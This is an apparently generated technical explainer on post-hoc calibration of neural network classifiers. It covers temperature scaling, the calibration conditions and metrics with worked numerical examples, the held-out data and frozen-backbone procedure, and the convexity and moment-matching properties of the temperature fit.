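# Post-hoc calibration with a small output layer on a frozen network

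## What calibrated probabilities are and what temperature scaling does

Post-hoc calibration corrects a classifier's probabilities after training. A neural network classifier assigns each input to one of K classes and outputs a probability for every class. These probabilities often don't match the outcomes. For example, a network may be right on only 75% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence. To correct the probabilities without retraining the network, practitioners freeze its weights and fit a small function of its outputs on labelled examples kept out of training. The frozen network is called the *backbone*, the small function is the *calibration layer*, and the labelled examples are the *calibration set*.

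The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. On 15 occasions the forecast was between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%. One day's weather can't show whether such a forecast was right or wrong, so calibration has to be checked over the whole group. Calibrated probabilities make decisions simpler. Someone who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss can act whenever the calibrated probability is above 4/(4+1) = 0.8. With miscalibrated probabilities, they have to search for a new threshold whenever that ratio changes.

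### From logits to probabilities

For each input the backbone produces K real numbers, z₁ to z_K, known as *logits*. A higher logit means a more probable class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Every exponential is positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Adding the same constant c to all the logits multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), which cancels, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both give the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The ratio p₁/p₂ equals exp(z₁ − z₂), which is about 2.72 here.

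Temperature scaling can also be applied to models that release probabilities but no logits. The logarithm of a class's probability equals its logit minus a constant that all the classes share, so log-probabilities can replace the missing logits. The constant itself can't be recovered from them, and it can affect the output of some larger calibration layers.

### Three conditions that go by the name of calibration

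*Full calibration* concerns the whole probability vector. Among all inputs that receive the vector q, each class k must occur with frequency qₖ, so P(Y = k | p = q) = qₖ. *Classwise calibration* considers each class separately. Among inputs that receive probability s for class k, a fraction s must belong to class k, whatever the other probabilities are. *Top-label calibration* concerns only the highest probability, called the confidence. Among inputs with confidence c, a fraction c of the predictions must be correct. Names vary between papers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists "joint", "canonical" and "strong" as synonyms for full calibration, and "confidence calibration" as a synonym for top-label calibration.

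*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example that distinguishes the conditions. In it, a three-class classifier makes six different predictions, each equally often.

| Predicted probabilities | Actual class frequencies |
|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0%, 70%, 30% |
| 30%, 10%, 60% | 20%, 20%, 60% |
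| 30%, 60%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 70%, 0%, 30% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |

Confidence is 60% in every row, and the predicted class is correct in 60%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 50% of cases. These average 60%, so top-label calibration holds. Classwise calibration also holds. For example, class 1 receives a probability of 10% in the first two rows, and its actual frequencies there are 20% and 0%, which average 10%. The other entries average out in the same way. But full calibration fails in every row, because the two columns differ.

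Such errors can matter even when the top label is right. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe a vehicle whose classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to "no creature" and the remaining 0.1 to either "person" or "animal". Checking only the top label does not distinguish these two outputs, although the difference would matter to a driver.

Full calibration implies the other two conditions, because frequencies that are right for every vector stay right when vectors are pooled into larger groups. Neither weaker condition implies the other. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an example with 40 inputs that satisfies classwise calibration but not top-label calibration, because the 20 inputs with confidence 0.4 have an accuracy of only 0.35. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) give an example that satisfies top-label calibration but not classwise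 calibration. It has two equally common kinds of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for one kind and disease 2 for the other, both with confidence 0.6. Its disease 1 predictions are right 20% of the time, and its disease 2 predictions are always right. Pooled accuracy is 60%, as top-label calibration requires, but that figure is wrong for both kinds of patient. Gupta and Ramdas therefore reserve the term "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition that also separates inputs by predicted class. This report uses the more common, weaker sense.

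With two classes, full and classwise calibration are equivalent, because one probability determines the other. Vaicenavicius and colleagues treat the top-label condition as equivalent too, but that is true only if one checks it separately for each predicted class. Suppose a model predicts (0.6, 0.4) for half the inputs and (0.4, 0.6) for the other half, and its top label is correct for 70% of the first half and 50% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 60%, which equals its confidence, so it meets the top-label condition over all inputs. But the actual class frequencies are (0.7, 0.3) in the first half and (0.5, 0.5) in the second, so both predicted vectors are wrong.

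Most published results concern calibration of the top label, because full calibration is hard to check. Few inputs share the same probability vector, and Gupta and Ramdas consider full calibration infeasible to verify with as few as four or five classes.

### Three measures on ten predictions

Ten inputs from a worked example by Silva Filho and colleagues are enough to compute the usual measures. Four inputs receive the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0); three of them belong to class 1 and one to class 2. The other six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2); one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3. (A softmax of finite logits never gives an exact zero, but the zero keeps the arithmetic short.)

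*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL), also known as log loss or cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p for the true class. The three correct predictions at 0.9 contribute 0.105 each, and the mistake in that group contributes 2.303. In the second group, the correct prediction contributes 0.511 and the five mistakes contribute 1.609 each. The average over all ten predictions is 1.118. Confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply, and a probability of zero for the true class makes it infinite.

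The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), summed over classes and averaged over inputs. It ranges from 0 to 2, though some authors halve it. Each correct prediction at 0.9 contributes 0.02, the mistake at 0.9 contributes 1.62, the correct prediction at 0.6 contributes 0.24, and each of the last five contributes 1.04. The average is 0.712.

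*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its share of the inputs. Suppose 40% of inputs get confidence 0.9 with accuracy 3/4, a gap of 0.15, and the other 60% get confidence 0.6 with accuracy 1/6, a gap of 0.433. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.433 = 0.32. This is the usual version of ECE, which uses only the top label, and its value depends on the choice of bins.

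NLL and the Brier score are both *proper scores*, which means that, on average, no prediction does better than the true class probabilities. ECE lacks this property, and a classifier can reach a perfect ECE by ignoring its input. For example, if it predicts the overall class frequencies, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), for all ten inputs, its confidence and accuracy are both 0.4, so its ECE is zero.

### Calibration error and refinement error

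A proper score measures both kinds of fault and splits into one part for each. Both parts depend on the actual class frequencies among inputs that share a prediction. In the example, these are (3/4, 1/4, 0) for the first group and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) for the second. The *calibration error* is the average distance from the predictions to these frequencies. The *refinement error* is the loss that remains after replacing the predictions with the frequencies. For NLL, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), where q is the actual frequencies and p the prediction, and the remaining loss is the entropy of q, −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. For the Brier score, the two parts are the squared distance between p and q and Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ).

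| | Total | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.118 | 0.286 | 0.832 |
| Brier score | 0.712 | 0.195 | 0.517 |

Refinement error arises because inputs of different classes share the same prediction. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this error equals the lowest expected loss that any function of the predictions can reach. In the example, an ideal calibration layer would thus cut the NLL by 0.286, and no layer that receives only these probabilities could bring it below 0.832.

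However, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena* that a layer can increase refinement error when it merges different predictions into the same output, and leaves it unchanged when it maps them to different outputs. The constant prediction above is the extreme case of merging, and its NLL of 1.055 is all refinement error.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Temperature scaling is a calibration layer with one parameter, a positive number T called the *temperature*. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

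p = softmax(z/T)

For the logits (2, 1, 0), three temperatures give these probabilities:

| T | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits and moves each probability towards 1/K, while a temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the top class, unless there is a tie. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't reorder them, so the top class and the accuracy are the same at every temperature. Refinement error doesn't change either, because different probability vectors remain different.

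Temperature scaling raises each original probability to the power β = 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. Practitioners usually choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on the calibration set.

The best temperature for the ten predictions is about 5.9, which lowers the NLL from 1.118 to 0.927. No temperature can remove the remaining 0.095 of calibration error. Perfect calibration would turn (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), which makes class 2 the predicted class and raises accuracy from four correct answers in ten to six. Only a layer that treats the classes differently can make this change, and because such a layer can change predictions, it can also lower accuracy.

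Temperature scaling has a similar limit on real networks. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) applied it to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Afterwards, a statistical test at the 1% significance level rejected classwise calibration (p < 0.0001) but not top-label calibration (p = 0.017). For two of the classes the errors ran in opposite directions, and a single temperature cannot push one class up and another down.

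### From Cox's test to deep networks

Mattei and Loureiro trace the formula to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test binary predictions. Cox's null hypothesis was β = 1. An estimate above 1 meant the probabilities varied too little, and an estimate between 0 and 1 meant they varied too much. Medical researchers still use versions of the test.

John Platt's 1999 method had a different purpose, which was to get probabilities from support vector machines. These classifiers, common at the time, output only a signed distance from a decision boundary. Platt converted that distance z into a probability σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and fitted a and b. The slope a has the same role as β. The offset b shifts the point where the probability crosses one half, so Platt scaling can change the predicted class.

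In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) brought the one-parameter version to deep networks and popularized it. They knew of no earlier use of it for calibration. They found that the networks of the time were mostly overconfident, and that a single temperature often removed most of the calibration error. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 image classes, it reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. The machine-learning library scikit-learn now includes temperature scaling.

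On the same network, Guo and colleagues also tried a layer with a full matrix of weights and an offset for each class, a total of 10,100 parameters. ECE rose to 25.49%, worse than with no calibration. This result long counted against larger layers, but evidence from 2026 is more favourable. In the nearly 2,000 experiments of *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that a matrix layer of the same size ranked first on average among methods for three or more classes, provided it was fitted with penalties suited to the number of classes and examples. Without such penalties, it barely improved on a single temperature. Choosing a layer therefore requires judging how many parameters beyond the temperature a given calibration set can support, and what each addition risks.

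## Preparing held-out data and blocking gradients to the backbone

The procedure for fitting a calibration layer is the same whatever its number of parameters. It usually has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set, a calibration set and a test set.
2. Train the backbone on the training set, freeze its weights and switch it to evaluation mode.
3. Run it once on the calibration set and store the logits and labels.
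4. Fit the calibration layer to the stored values by minimising the NLL.
5. Measure the calibrated probabilities on the test set.

In *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers*, Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) used the customary CIFAR-10 split of 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for calibration. The dataset has another 10,000 for testing.

### Dividing the data

The test set has to be separate from the calibration set because a calibration layer can overfit, so its error on the calibration set is usually lower than its error on new data. Related examples, such as several scans of one patient, belong in the same set. Otherwise the backbone will in effect have trained on part of the calibration data.

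Most projects already keep a validation set to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues also used this set to fit the temperature. This saves data, and fitting a single parameter carries little risk of overfitting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks pretrained on geospatial data, instead reserved 400 validation examples for the temperature, chose the other settings on the remaining examples, and then added those remaining examples to the training set for a final round of training.

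When labelled examples are too scarce for a separate test set, cross-fitting can replace it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes fitting the layer on four fifths of the examples, applying it to the remaining fifth, and rotating until every example has a probability from a layer fitted without it. The final measurement then uses all the examples. But they all come from the same source, so this check can't show how well the layer would work on data from another source.

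Cross-fitting also helps when one calibrator corrects the output of another. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compared three ways of using 200 labelled examples to fit a tree-based calibrator and a second correction on top of it. These are averages over 20 random seeds:

| Use of the 200 examples | NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them for both steps | 1.388 | 33.2% | 64.9% |
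| Half for each step | 0.620 | 9.6% | 68.2% |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 0.595 | 7.6% | 70.2% |

### Why the training set gives the wrong answer

The layer needs held-out data because a backbone is often well calibrated on its training data but poorly calibrated on new data. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) measured calibration on both throughout training. One of their networks was a small vision transformer trained on 10,000 images of cars and trucks. Early in training, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training images and new images, even though it misclassified more than 20% of the new ones. After about 1,000 batches, ECE fell towards zero on the training images but rose on new images until it was close to the error rate.

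A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. Its confidence then approaches 100% on nearly every input, including new ones. If it is wrong on 8% of new images, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy rises to about 8 percentage points.

Carrell and colleagues found that, across several architectures, test and training ECE differed by less than test and training error did. They don't claim this always holds. When it does, a network that performs about as well on new data as on its training data needs little correction.

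If small changes to the backbone's last layer no longer lower the training NLL, fitting the temperature T on the training set gives T = 1, which corrects nothing. The last layer computes the logits as z = Wh + b from a vector of features h, so dividing the logits by T is the same as dividing W and b by T. Moving T slightly away from 1 therefore doesn't lower the training NLL either, and because the NLL is convex in 1/T, no other temperature does better. If the backbone classifies every training example correctly, lowering T always lowers the training NLL, so the fit makes an overconfident network even more confident.

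In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) found that fitting a calibration layer to the same examples they had used to fine-tune language models gave exactly the same results as fine-tuning alone.

### Running the backbone once

Evaluation mode is necessary because some layers behave differently in training mode. Dropout sets a random subset of internal values to zero, so the same image gets different logits on each pass. Batch normalisation rescales internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch, so an image's logits depend on the other images in the batch. It also updates running averages of the mean and variance. Evaluation mode turns dropout off and makes batch normalisation use the stored averages without changing them.

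Blocking gradients does not stop batch normalisation from updating its running averages, which change whenever data pass through the network in training mode. By default, PyTorch moves each average a tenth of the way towards the new batch's value. One pass over 5,000 calibration images in batches of 128 takes 40 batches, which reduces the weight of the original averages to 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. This leaks information about the calibration inputs, though not their labels, into the backbone. The network's predictions and accuracy can change, and the output layer is fitted to logits that the final network doesn't produce. A common cause is a command that switches the whole model, including the backbone, to training mode. Most transformers use layer normalisation instead, which keeps no running averages, but they may still contain dropout, which is active in training mode.

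With the backbone in evaluation mode, there are two equivalent ways to fit the calibration layer g, whose parameters are phi.

```
# A: store the outputs
backbone.eval()
Z = backbone(X_cal)                     # one pass, no gradients
repeat:
    loss = NLL(softmax(g(Z, phi)), Y_cal)
    phi  = phi - rate * gradient(loss, phi)

# B: recompute the outputs behind a stop-gradient
backbone.eval()
repeat:
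    Z    = stop_gradient(backbone(X_cal))
    loss = NLL(softmax(g(Z, phi)), Y_cal)
    phi  = phi - rate * gradient(loss, phi)
```

Let θ be the backbone's weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is the product of ∂loss/∂Z and ∂Z/∂θ. The stop-gradient operation, which PyTorch calls "detach", leaves the values of Z unchanged but treats ∂Z/∂θ as zero, so no gradient reaches θ. The gradient with respect to phi depends only on the values of Z, which are the same in both versions. A and B therefore produce the same layer, apart from rounding, if they start from the same point.

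Storing the outputs is usually more efficient than recomputing them. The logits of 5,000 images in ten classes are only 50,000 numbers, and fitting requires no further pass through the backbone. All of *CalArena* works this way, and Berta and colleagues fit its stored predictions into 1.71 GB. Recomputing makes sense mainly when the inputs vary between passes, as with random crops.

*CalArena* stores probabilities instead of logits. In the image experiments that had both, fitting on log-probabilities was never significantly worse than fitting on logits. Logits are still safer to store, because a very confident softmax can round to exactly 0 or 1 and lose the differences between them.

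A stop-gradient doesn't always keep the backbone's weights fixed. Some optimizers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight passed to them, in some libraries even when the gradient is zero. The optimizer should therefore receive only the calibration layer's parameters.

*Calibration Attention* (2025) adds a small network that computes a separate temperature for each image from a vision transformer's internal summary of that image. It deliberately trains this network together with the backbone, so gradients from the temperature change the backbone's features. This makes it a training method rather than post-hoc calibration.

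### When the fitted layer gives calibrated probabilities

Rahimi and colleagues prove a theorem about when minimising the NLL in this way leads to calibration. Let z be the backbone's logits for an input. If g has the lowest expected NLL of all functions that turn K numbers into K numbers, then for every class k

P(Y = k | g(z)) = softmax(g(z))ₖ

This is full calibration. An older result, credited to Bishop (1994), required the whole network to have the lowest expected NLL of any function of the input. That is hardly achievable with images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers but only ten logits. The newer condition concerns only the step from logits to probabilities, so the backbone can be far from optimal, for example because its training stopped early.

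The proof treats the logits as if they were the input. Take all inputs with the same logits z, and let rₖ be the frequency of class k among them. If the layer gives them the probabilities q, their expected NLL is

−Σ rₖ ln qₖ = −Σ rₖ ln rₖ + Σ rₖ ln(rₖ/qₖ)

The first term is the entropy, which doesn't depend on the layer, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive unless q = r. Because g can be any function, it can take a separate value for each z, and setting g(z)ₖ = ln rₖ makes the divergence zero everywhere. (If some rₖ is zero, a softmax can only approach this minimum.) The best layer therefore outputs the actual class frequencies for each z. Logits that produce the same output have the same class frequencies, so pooling them leaves the output calibrated.

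The theorem assumes that the output layer can be any function, but practical layers are far more restricted. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a restricted fit is miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Two equally common classes have a single feature x, spread evenly from −3 to 1 for class 0 and from −1 to 3 for class 1. Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally frequent, and outside that range x determines the class. The best logistic regression has a slope of about 1.45. Near x = 1 it gives class 1 a probability of about 81%, but the actual frequency is 50% just below x = 1 and 100% just above it. If x were the difference between a backbone's two logits, temperature scaling would fail in the same way, because the temperature sets only the slope.

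In other cases a restricted layer is enough. Berta and colleagues prove that a single temperature removes all calibration error from a linear classifier when two equally common classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. If one class is more common, the layer also needs an offset.

The theorem also concerns the expected loss over the whole population, whereas a calibration set is a finite sample. An unrestricted function could assign a probability of nearly 1 to the correct label of every calibration example, provided that no two examples with different labels share the same logits. Its NLL on the calibration set would be almost zero, but it would be useless on new inputs. Rahimi and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem. Their larger layers could be very well calibrated on the calibration set and less so on the test set, though still far better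 than the original network. In practice, layers therefore need some restriction or penalty, even though the theorem allows none.

Coming close to the minimum is still worthwhile, because Błasiok and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error for two classes. They consider corrections that add an adjustment to each probability p, where the adjustment can't change faster than p itself. If the best such correction would lower the squared error by δ, the *smooth calibration error*, a measure that doesn't use bins, is at most √δ. For instance, if no such correction could lower the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

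The calibration data must also come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. Otherwise even the ideal layer reproduces the class frequencies of the wrong population.

### What a function of the outputs cannot change

An ideal layer gives the class frequencies for each backbone output, which can differ from the class probabilities for each input. Suppose a backbone produces the same logits for daylight and night photos, which are equally common, and that 90% of the daylight photos and 50% of the night photos belong to class 1. The ideal layer gives every photo a 70% probability of class 1. These predictions are fully calibrated, but a model that gave 90% for daylight photos and 50% for night photos would have an NLL of 0.509 instead of 0.611.

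The 0.611 is the backbone's refinement error, which no function of the logits can reduce. Berta and colleagues divide refinement error into an *irreducible loss*, which remains even if the model predicts the true probabilities for each input, and a *grouping loss*, which arises when inputs with different true probabilities share an output. If nothing else in the photos helps to identify the class, the irreducible loss here is 0.509 and the grouping loss is 0.102.

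The limit depends on the layer's input. A layer that uses the constant shared by the raw logits could in principle go below the refinement error of the probabilities, though not below that of the logits. The comparison in *CalArena* suggests that this constant helps little in practice.

Since post-hoc calibration can't repair refinement error, Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the backbone with the lowest refinement error, even if its validation loss is higher. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they fit a temperature and record the resulting validation NLL, then keep the model from the epoch with the lowest value. They tested this on two image classifiers and three datasets, with ten training runs for each combination. It generally gave a lower test NLL than stopping at the lowest ordinary validation loss and fitting a temperature afterwards. It also helped on most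 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller ones were noisy.

### Cutting the network before its last layer

Reducing refinement error requires information that the logits lack. One option is to freeze the network up to its features and retrain only the layers after them, which can then use distinctions that the old logits lost. Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, tested this on a wide residual network, an image classifier with 640 features before its output layers. With ten classes, even a single new linear layer on those features would have 6,410 parameters, compared with one for temperature scaling, and could change any prediction.

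Their two-stage method first trains the whole network as usual. It then freezes the feature layers, replaces the output layers with three new ones and trains these from scratch on the same training set, stopping when the validation loss is lowest. They compared it with the original network and with temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | Measure | Original network | With a temperature | Two-stage training |
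|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 5.88% | 4.40% | 2.18% |
| | NLL | 0.494 | 0.297 | 0.248 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 21.74% | 15.24% | 7.07% |
| | NLL | 2.259 | 1.371 | 1.133 |
| SVHN | ECE | 3.48% | 1.88% | 0.43% |
| | NLL | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.184 |

Accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The extra layers alone don't explain the improvement, because a network with the same new layers trained in one stage had an ECE of 6.74% on CIFAR-10.

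Reusing the training set probably worked partly because of the stopping rule. Validation loss was lowest after 1.2 epochs on average, so held-out data did limit how confident the new layers could become. Jordahn and Olmos suggest that it also worked because the new layers can't move training examples arbitrarily far from the decision boundary when the features are frozen.

The table probably understates how much temperature scaling can reduce calibration error. On CIFAR-100 it left an ECE of 15.24%, but Rahimi and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of another wide residual network on the same dataset from 18.78% to 1.47%. The two-stage figures also come from the best of six layer widths, and on CIFAR-10 the ECE ranged from 2.11% to 7.43% depending on the width. In a separate test of detecting images from other datasets, the retrained network did slightly worse than the original on CIFAR-10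 and SVHN, and better on CIFAR-100.

Frozen features have become common with foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for many uses. Users often train only a linear layer on top, called a linear probe. (*Beyond Accuracy* does this and then fits a temperature to the logits of the probe, so the frozen network includes the probe.) In 2026, *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* tested whether training the probe with a loss designed for calibration improves on temperature scaling. It covered 15 combinations of dataset and model, and the results depended on the origin of the features:

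- CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. Any gains came from a direct penalty on the gap between confidence and accuracy, and there were not always gains.
- DINOv2 is a model trained on images without labels. Its features left little reliable room for improvement beyond temperature scaling.
- Convolutional networks trained on the same kind of images did best with losses that weight examples by their confidence or by their margin, the lead of one class over the others.

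No loss was best in every case, so retraining the last layer requires choosing a loss for the particular backbone. For some backbones, temperature scaling works about as well as retraining.

### Fine-tuning first, then calibrating

Fine-tuning changes the backbone, so it can reduce refinement error, but it also tends to cause overconfidence. Estienne and colleagues studied how to combine fine-tuning with calibration when labelled examples are scarce. They adapted two language models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), to five text classification tasks with between 2 and 77 classes. They divided each model's NLL by the NLL from always predicting the overall class frequencies, so a value above 1 means the model did worse than a predictor that ignores the text. Before adaptation, Llama was above 1 on four of the five tasks and reached 2.24 on the 77-class task, which concerned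 online banking queries.

Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of parameters, gave low error rates but overconfident probabilities. Some forms of regularisation, such as softening the labels, improved the probabilities but often raised the error rate slightly. A calibration layer could correct the overconfidence without this cost, but holding out examples for it would leave fewer for fine-tuning. Estienne and colleagues therefore fine-tune twice:

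1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the examples.
2. Fit the calibration layer to this model's outputs on the other 30%.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it on all the examples.
4. Apply the fitted layer to the new model.

This departs from the usual rule because the final backbone did not supply the logits for fitting. The method relies on both models being overconfident to a similar degree, and no held-out adaptation data remain to check that. In experiments with adaptation sets of 32 to 2,464 examples, fine-tuning twice and applying a temperature matched or beat the alternatives on error rate and NLL for both language models. Those experiments used the same prompt format and kind of text for adaptation and evaluation, and Estienne and colleagues expect worse probabilities when these differ.

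Without fine-tuning, a single temperature did much worse than a layer that also had an offset for each class, which suggests that the models favoured some classes too strongly. After fine-tuning, the offsets no longer helped, and a single temperature worked best.

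## Fitting a single temperature

Temperature scaling has one parameter, so fitting it means finding the lowest point of a curve. The curve has a simpler shape as a function of β = 1/T than as a function of T. Let zᵢₖ be the logit of class k for calibration example i, and tᵢ the logit of that example's true class. With n examples, the NLL is

L(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ln Zᵢ(β) − β tᵢ], where Zᵢ(β) = Σₖ exp(β zᵢₖ)

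### Why the loss has one lowest point

Mattei and Loureiro derive both derivatives of this function. Differentiating ln Zᵢ gives Σₖ pᵢₖ zᵢₖ, where pᵢₖ is the probability of class k at the current temperature. This is the average of the example's logits, weighted by their probabilities. Call it mᵢ. The slope of the loss is then

L′(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − tᵢ)

As β rises, each probability pᵢₖ changes at the rate pᵢₖ(zᵢₖ − mᵢ), so mᵢ changes at the rate Σₖ pᵢₖ(zᵢₖ − mᵢ)². That is the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities:

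L″(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ Varᵢ(z)

A variance can't be negative, so L is convex. It is strictly convex unless, within every example, all classes have the same logit, in which case the temperature has no effect. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

Suppose a model makes ten binary predictions, each with a logit gap of 2 in favor of the predicted class, and seven are correct. At T = 1, the confidence is 0.881 and the mean NLL is 0.727. The derivative of the mean NLL with respect to β = 1/T is 2 × (confidence − 0.7), which is zero when the confidence is 0.7. At that point 2β = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so T is about 2.36, and the mean NLL falls to 0.611.

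The second derivative also indicates how precisely the data determine β. If the tempered probabilities are right, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(n L″). With L″ = 2² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84, ten cases give β = 0.42 with a standard error of 0.35, almost as large as the estimate itself. A thousand cases in the same proportions would reduce the standard error to 0.035, and one standard error either side of β would then put T between about 2.2 and 2.6.

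### What the best temperature matches

Multiplying the slope by β, then adding and subtracting ln Zᵢ, gives a more useful form:

β L′(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ (ln Zᵢ − β tᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ (ln Zᵢ − β mᵢ)

The first sum is the observed NLL. The second is the average entropy of the predictions, which is the NLL one would expect if the labels followed the model's probabilities. The two are equal at the minimum. When the model is overconfident, its NLL is higher than this entropy, so the slope is positive and the fit lowers β. When it is underconfident, the NLL is lower and the fit raises β.

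Statisticians call this *moment matching*. It gives a quick test of any fitted temperature, since the average NLL and the average entropy on the calibration set should be equal. For the ten three-class predictions in the opening section, both are 0.927 at the best temperature of 5.9.

The condition concerns averages over the whole calibration set, and errors in different groups can cancel. Add ten more binary cases to the first ten, this time with a logit gap of 4 and nine correct predictions. Alone, the new group would need a temperature of about 1.82. The joint fit gives about 1.98:

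| | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 | All 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.931 |
| Confidence at T = 1.98 | 0.733 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| Observed NLL at T = 1.98 | 0.614 | 0.326 | 0.470 |
| Average entropy at T = 1.98 | 0.580 | 0.360 | 0.470 |

The observed and expected losses agree overall but not within either group. The first group is still overconfident by 0.033, and the second has become underconfident by 0.017. These errors cancel because the slope weights each one by the logit gap, and 2 × 0.033 ≈ 4 × 0.017. Because of this weighting, the average confidence, 0.808, doesn't quite equal the accuracy.

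The joint temperature lowers the NLL from 0.573 to 0.470, close to the 0.468 that separate temperatures would reach, but the ECE is still 2.5%. A temperature that varies by input could correct both groups. A more flexible linear layer would risk changing the predicted class, since Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear layer that never changes it.

A fitted temperature doesn't guarantee the right class proportions either. Raising T makes each prediction less certain, but Mattei and Loureiro point out that the average prediction can become more certain. Suppose a model gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 on 80% of inputs and 0.01 on the rest, an average of 48.2%. At T = 2 these probabilities become 0.55 and 0.09. Both are closer to one half, but their average falls to 45.9%, which is further from one half. Anyone who uses average probabilities to estimate how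 common a class is should check them again after scaling.

### When there is no best temperature

The loss has a minimum at a finite, positive temperature only if its slope is negative at β = 0 and positive for large β. As β grows, mᵢ approaches the example's highest logit, so the slope approaches the average gap between the highest logit and the true class's logit. This average is positive if the calibration set contains at least one error.

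At β = 0, all classes are equally probable and mᵢ is the plain average of the logits. The slope there is negative only if the true class's logit is above mᵢ on average across all examples. Mattei and Loureiro give only the condition about errors, but this second condition is also needed. If four of the ten cases with a gap of 2 were correct, the slope at zero would be 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. The loss would then rise as β increased from zero, so the fit would push T towards infinity. A very high fitted temperature can therefore indicate a mistake in the data, such as class labels in the wrong order.

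A good classifier is more likely to have the opposite problem, a fitted temperature of zero. If it makes no errors on the calibration set, greater confidence always lowers the loss, so β grows without limit and T goes to zero. The tempered model then puts all its probability on the top class, and its first mistake on new data has an infinite NLL. This usually happens because the calibration set is too small. A classifier with 99% accuracy has about a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 examples. A temperature of zero would be appropriate if the inputs determined the class and the network had learned the rule perfectly.

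Mattei and Loureiro suggest, as one remedy, requiring β ≤ 1 so that calibration can never increase confidence. On an error-free calibration set, this gives T = 1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. That result is safe, but it doesn't correct an overconfident network. The constraint also prevents calibration from correcting a network that really is underconfident.

The other remedy is a form of Laplace smoothing, which Berta and colleagues use in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. After fitting the temperature on N examples, they mix the result with equal probabilities for all K classes:

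p_smoothed = N/(N + 1) × p_tempered + 1/(N + 1) × 1/K

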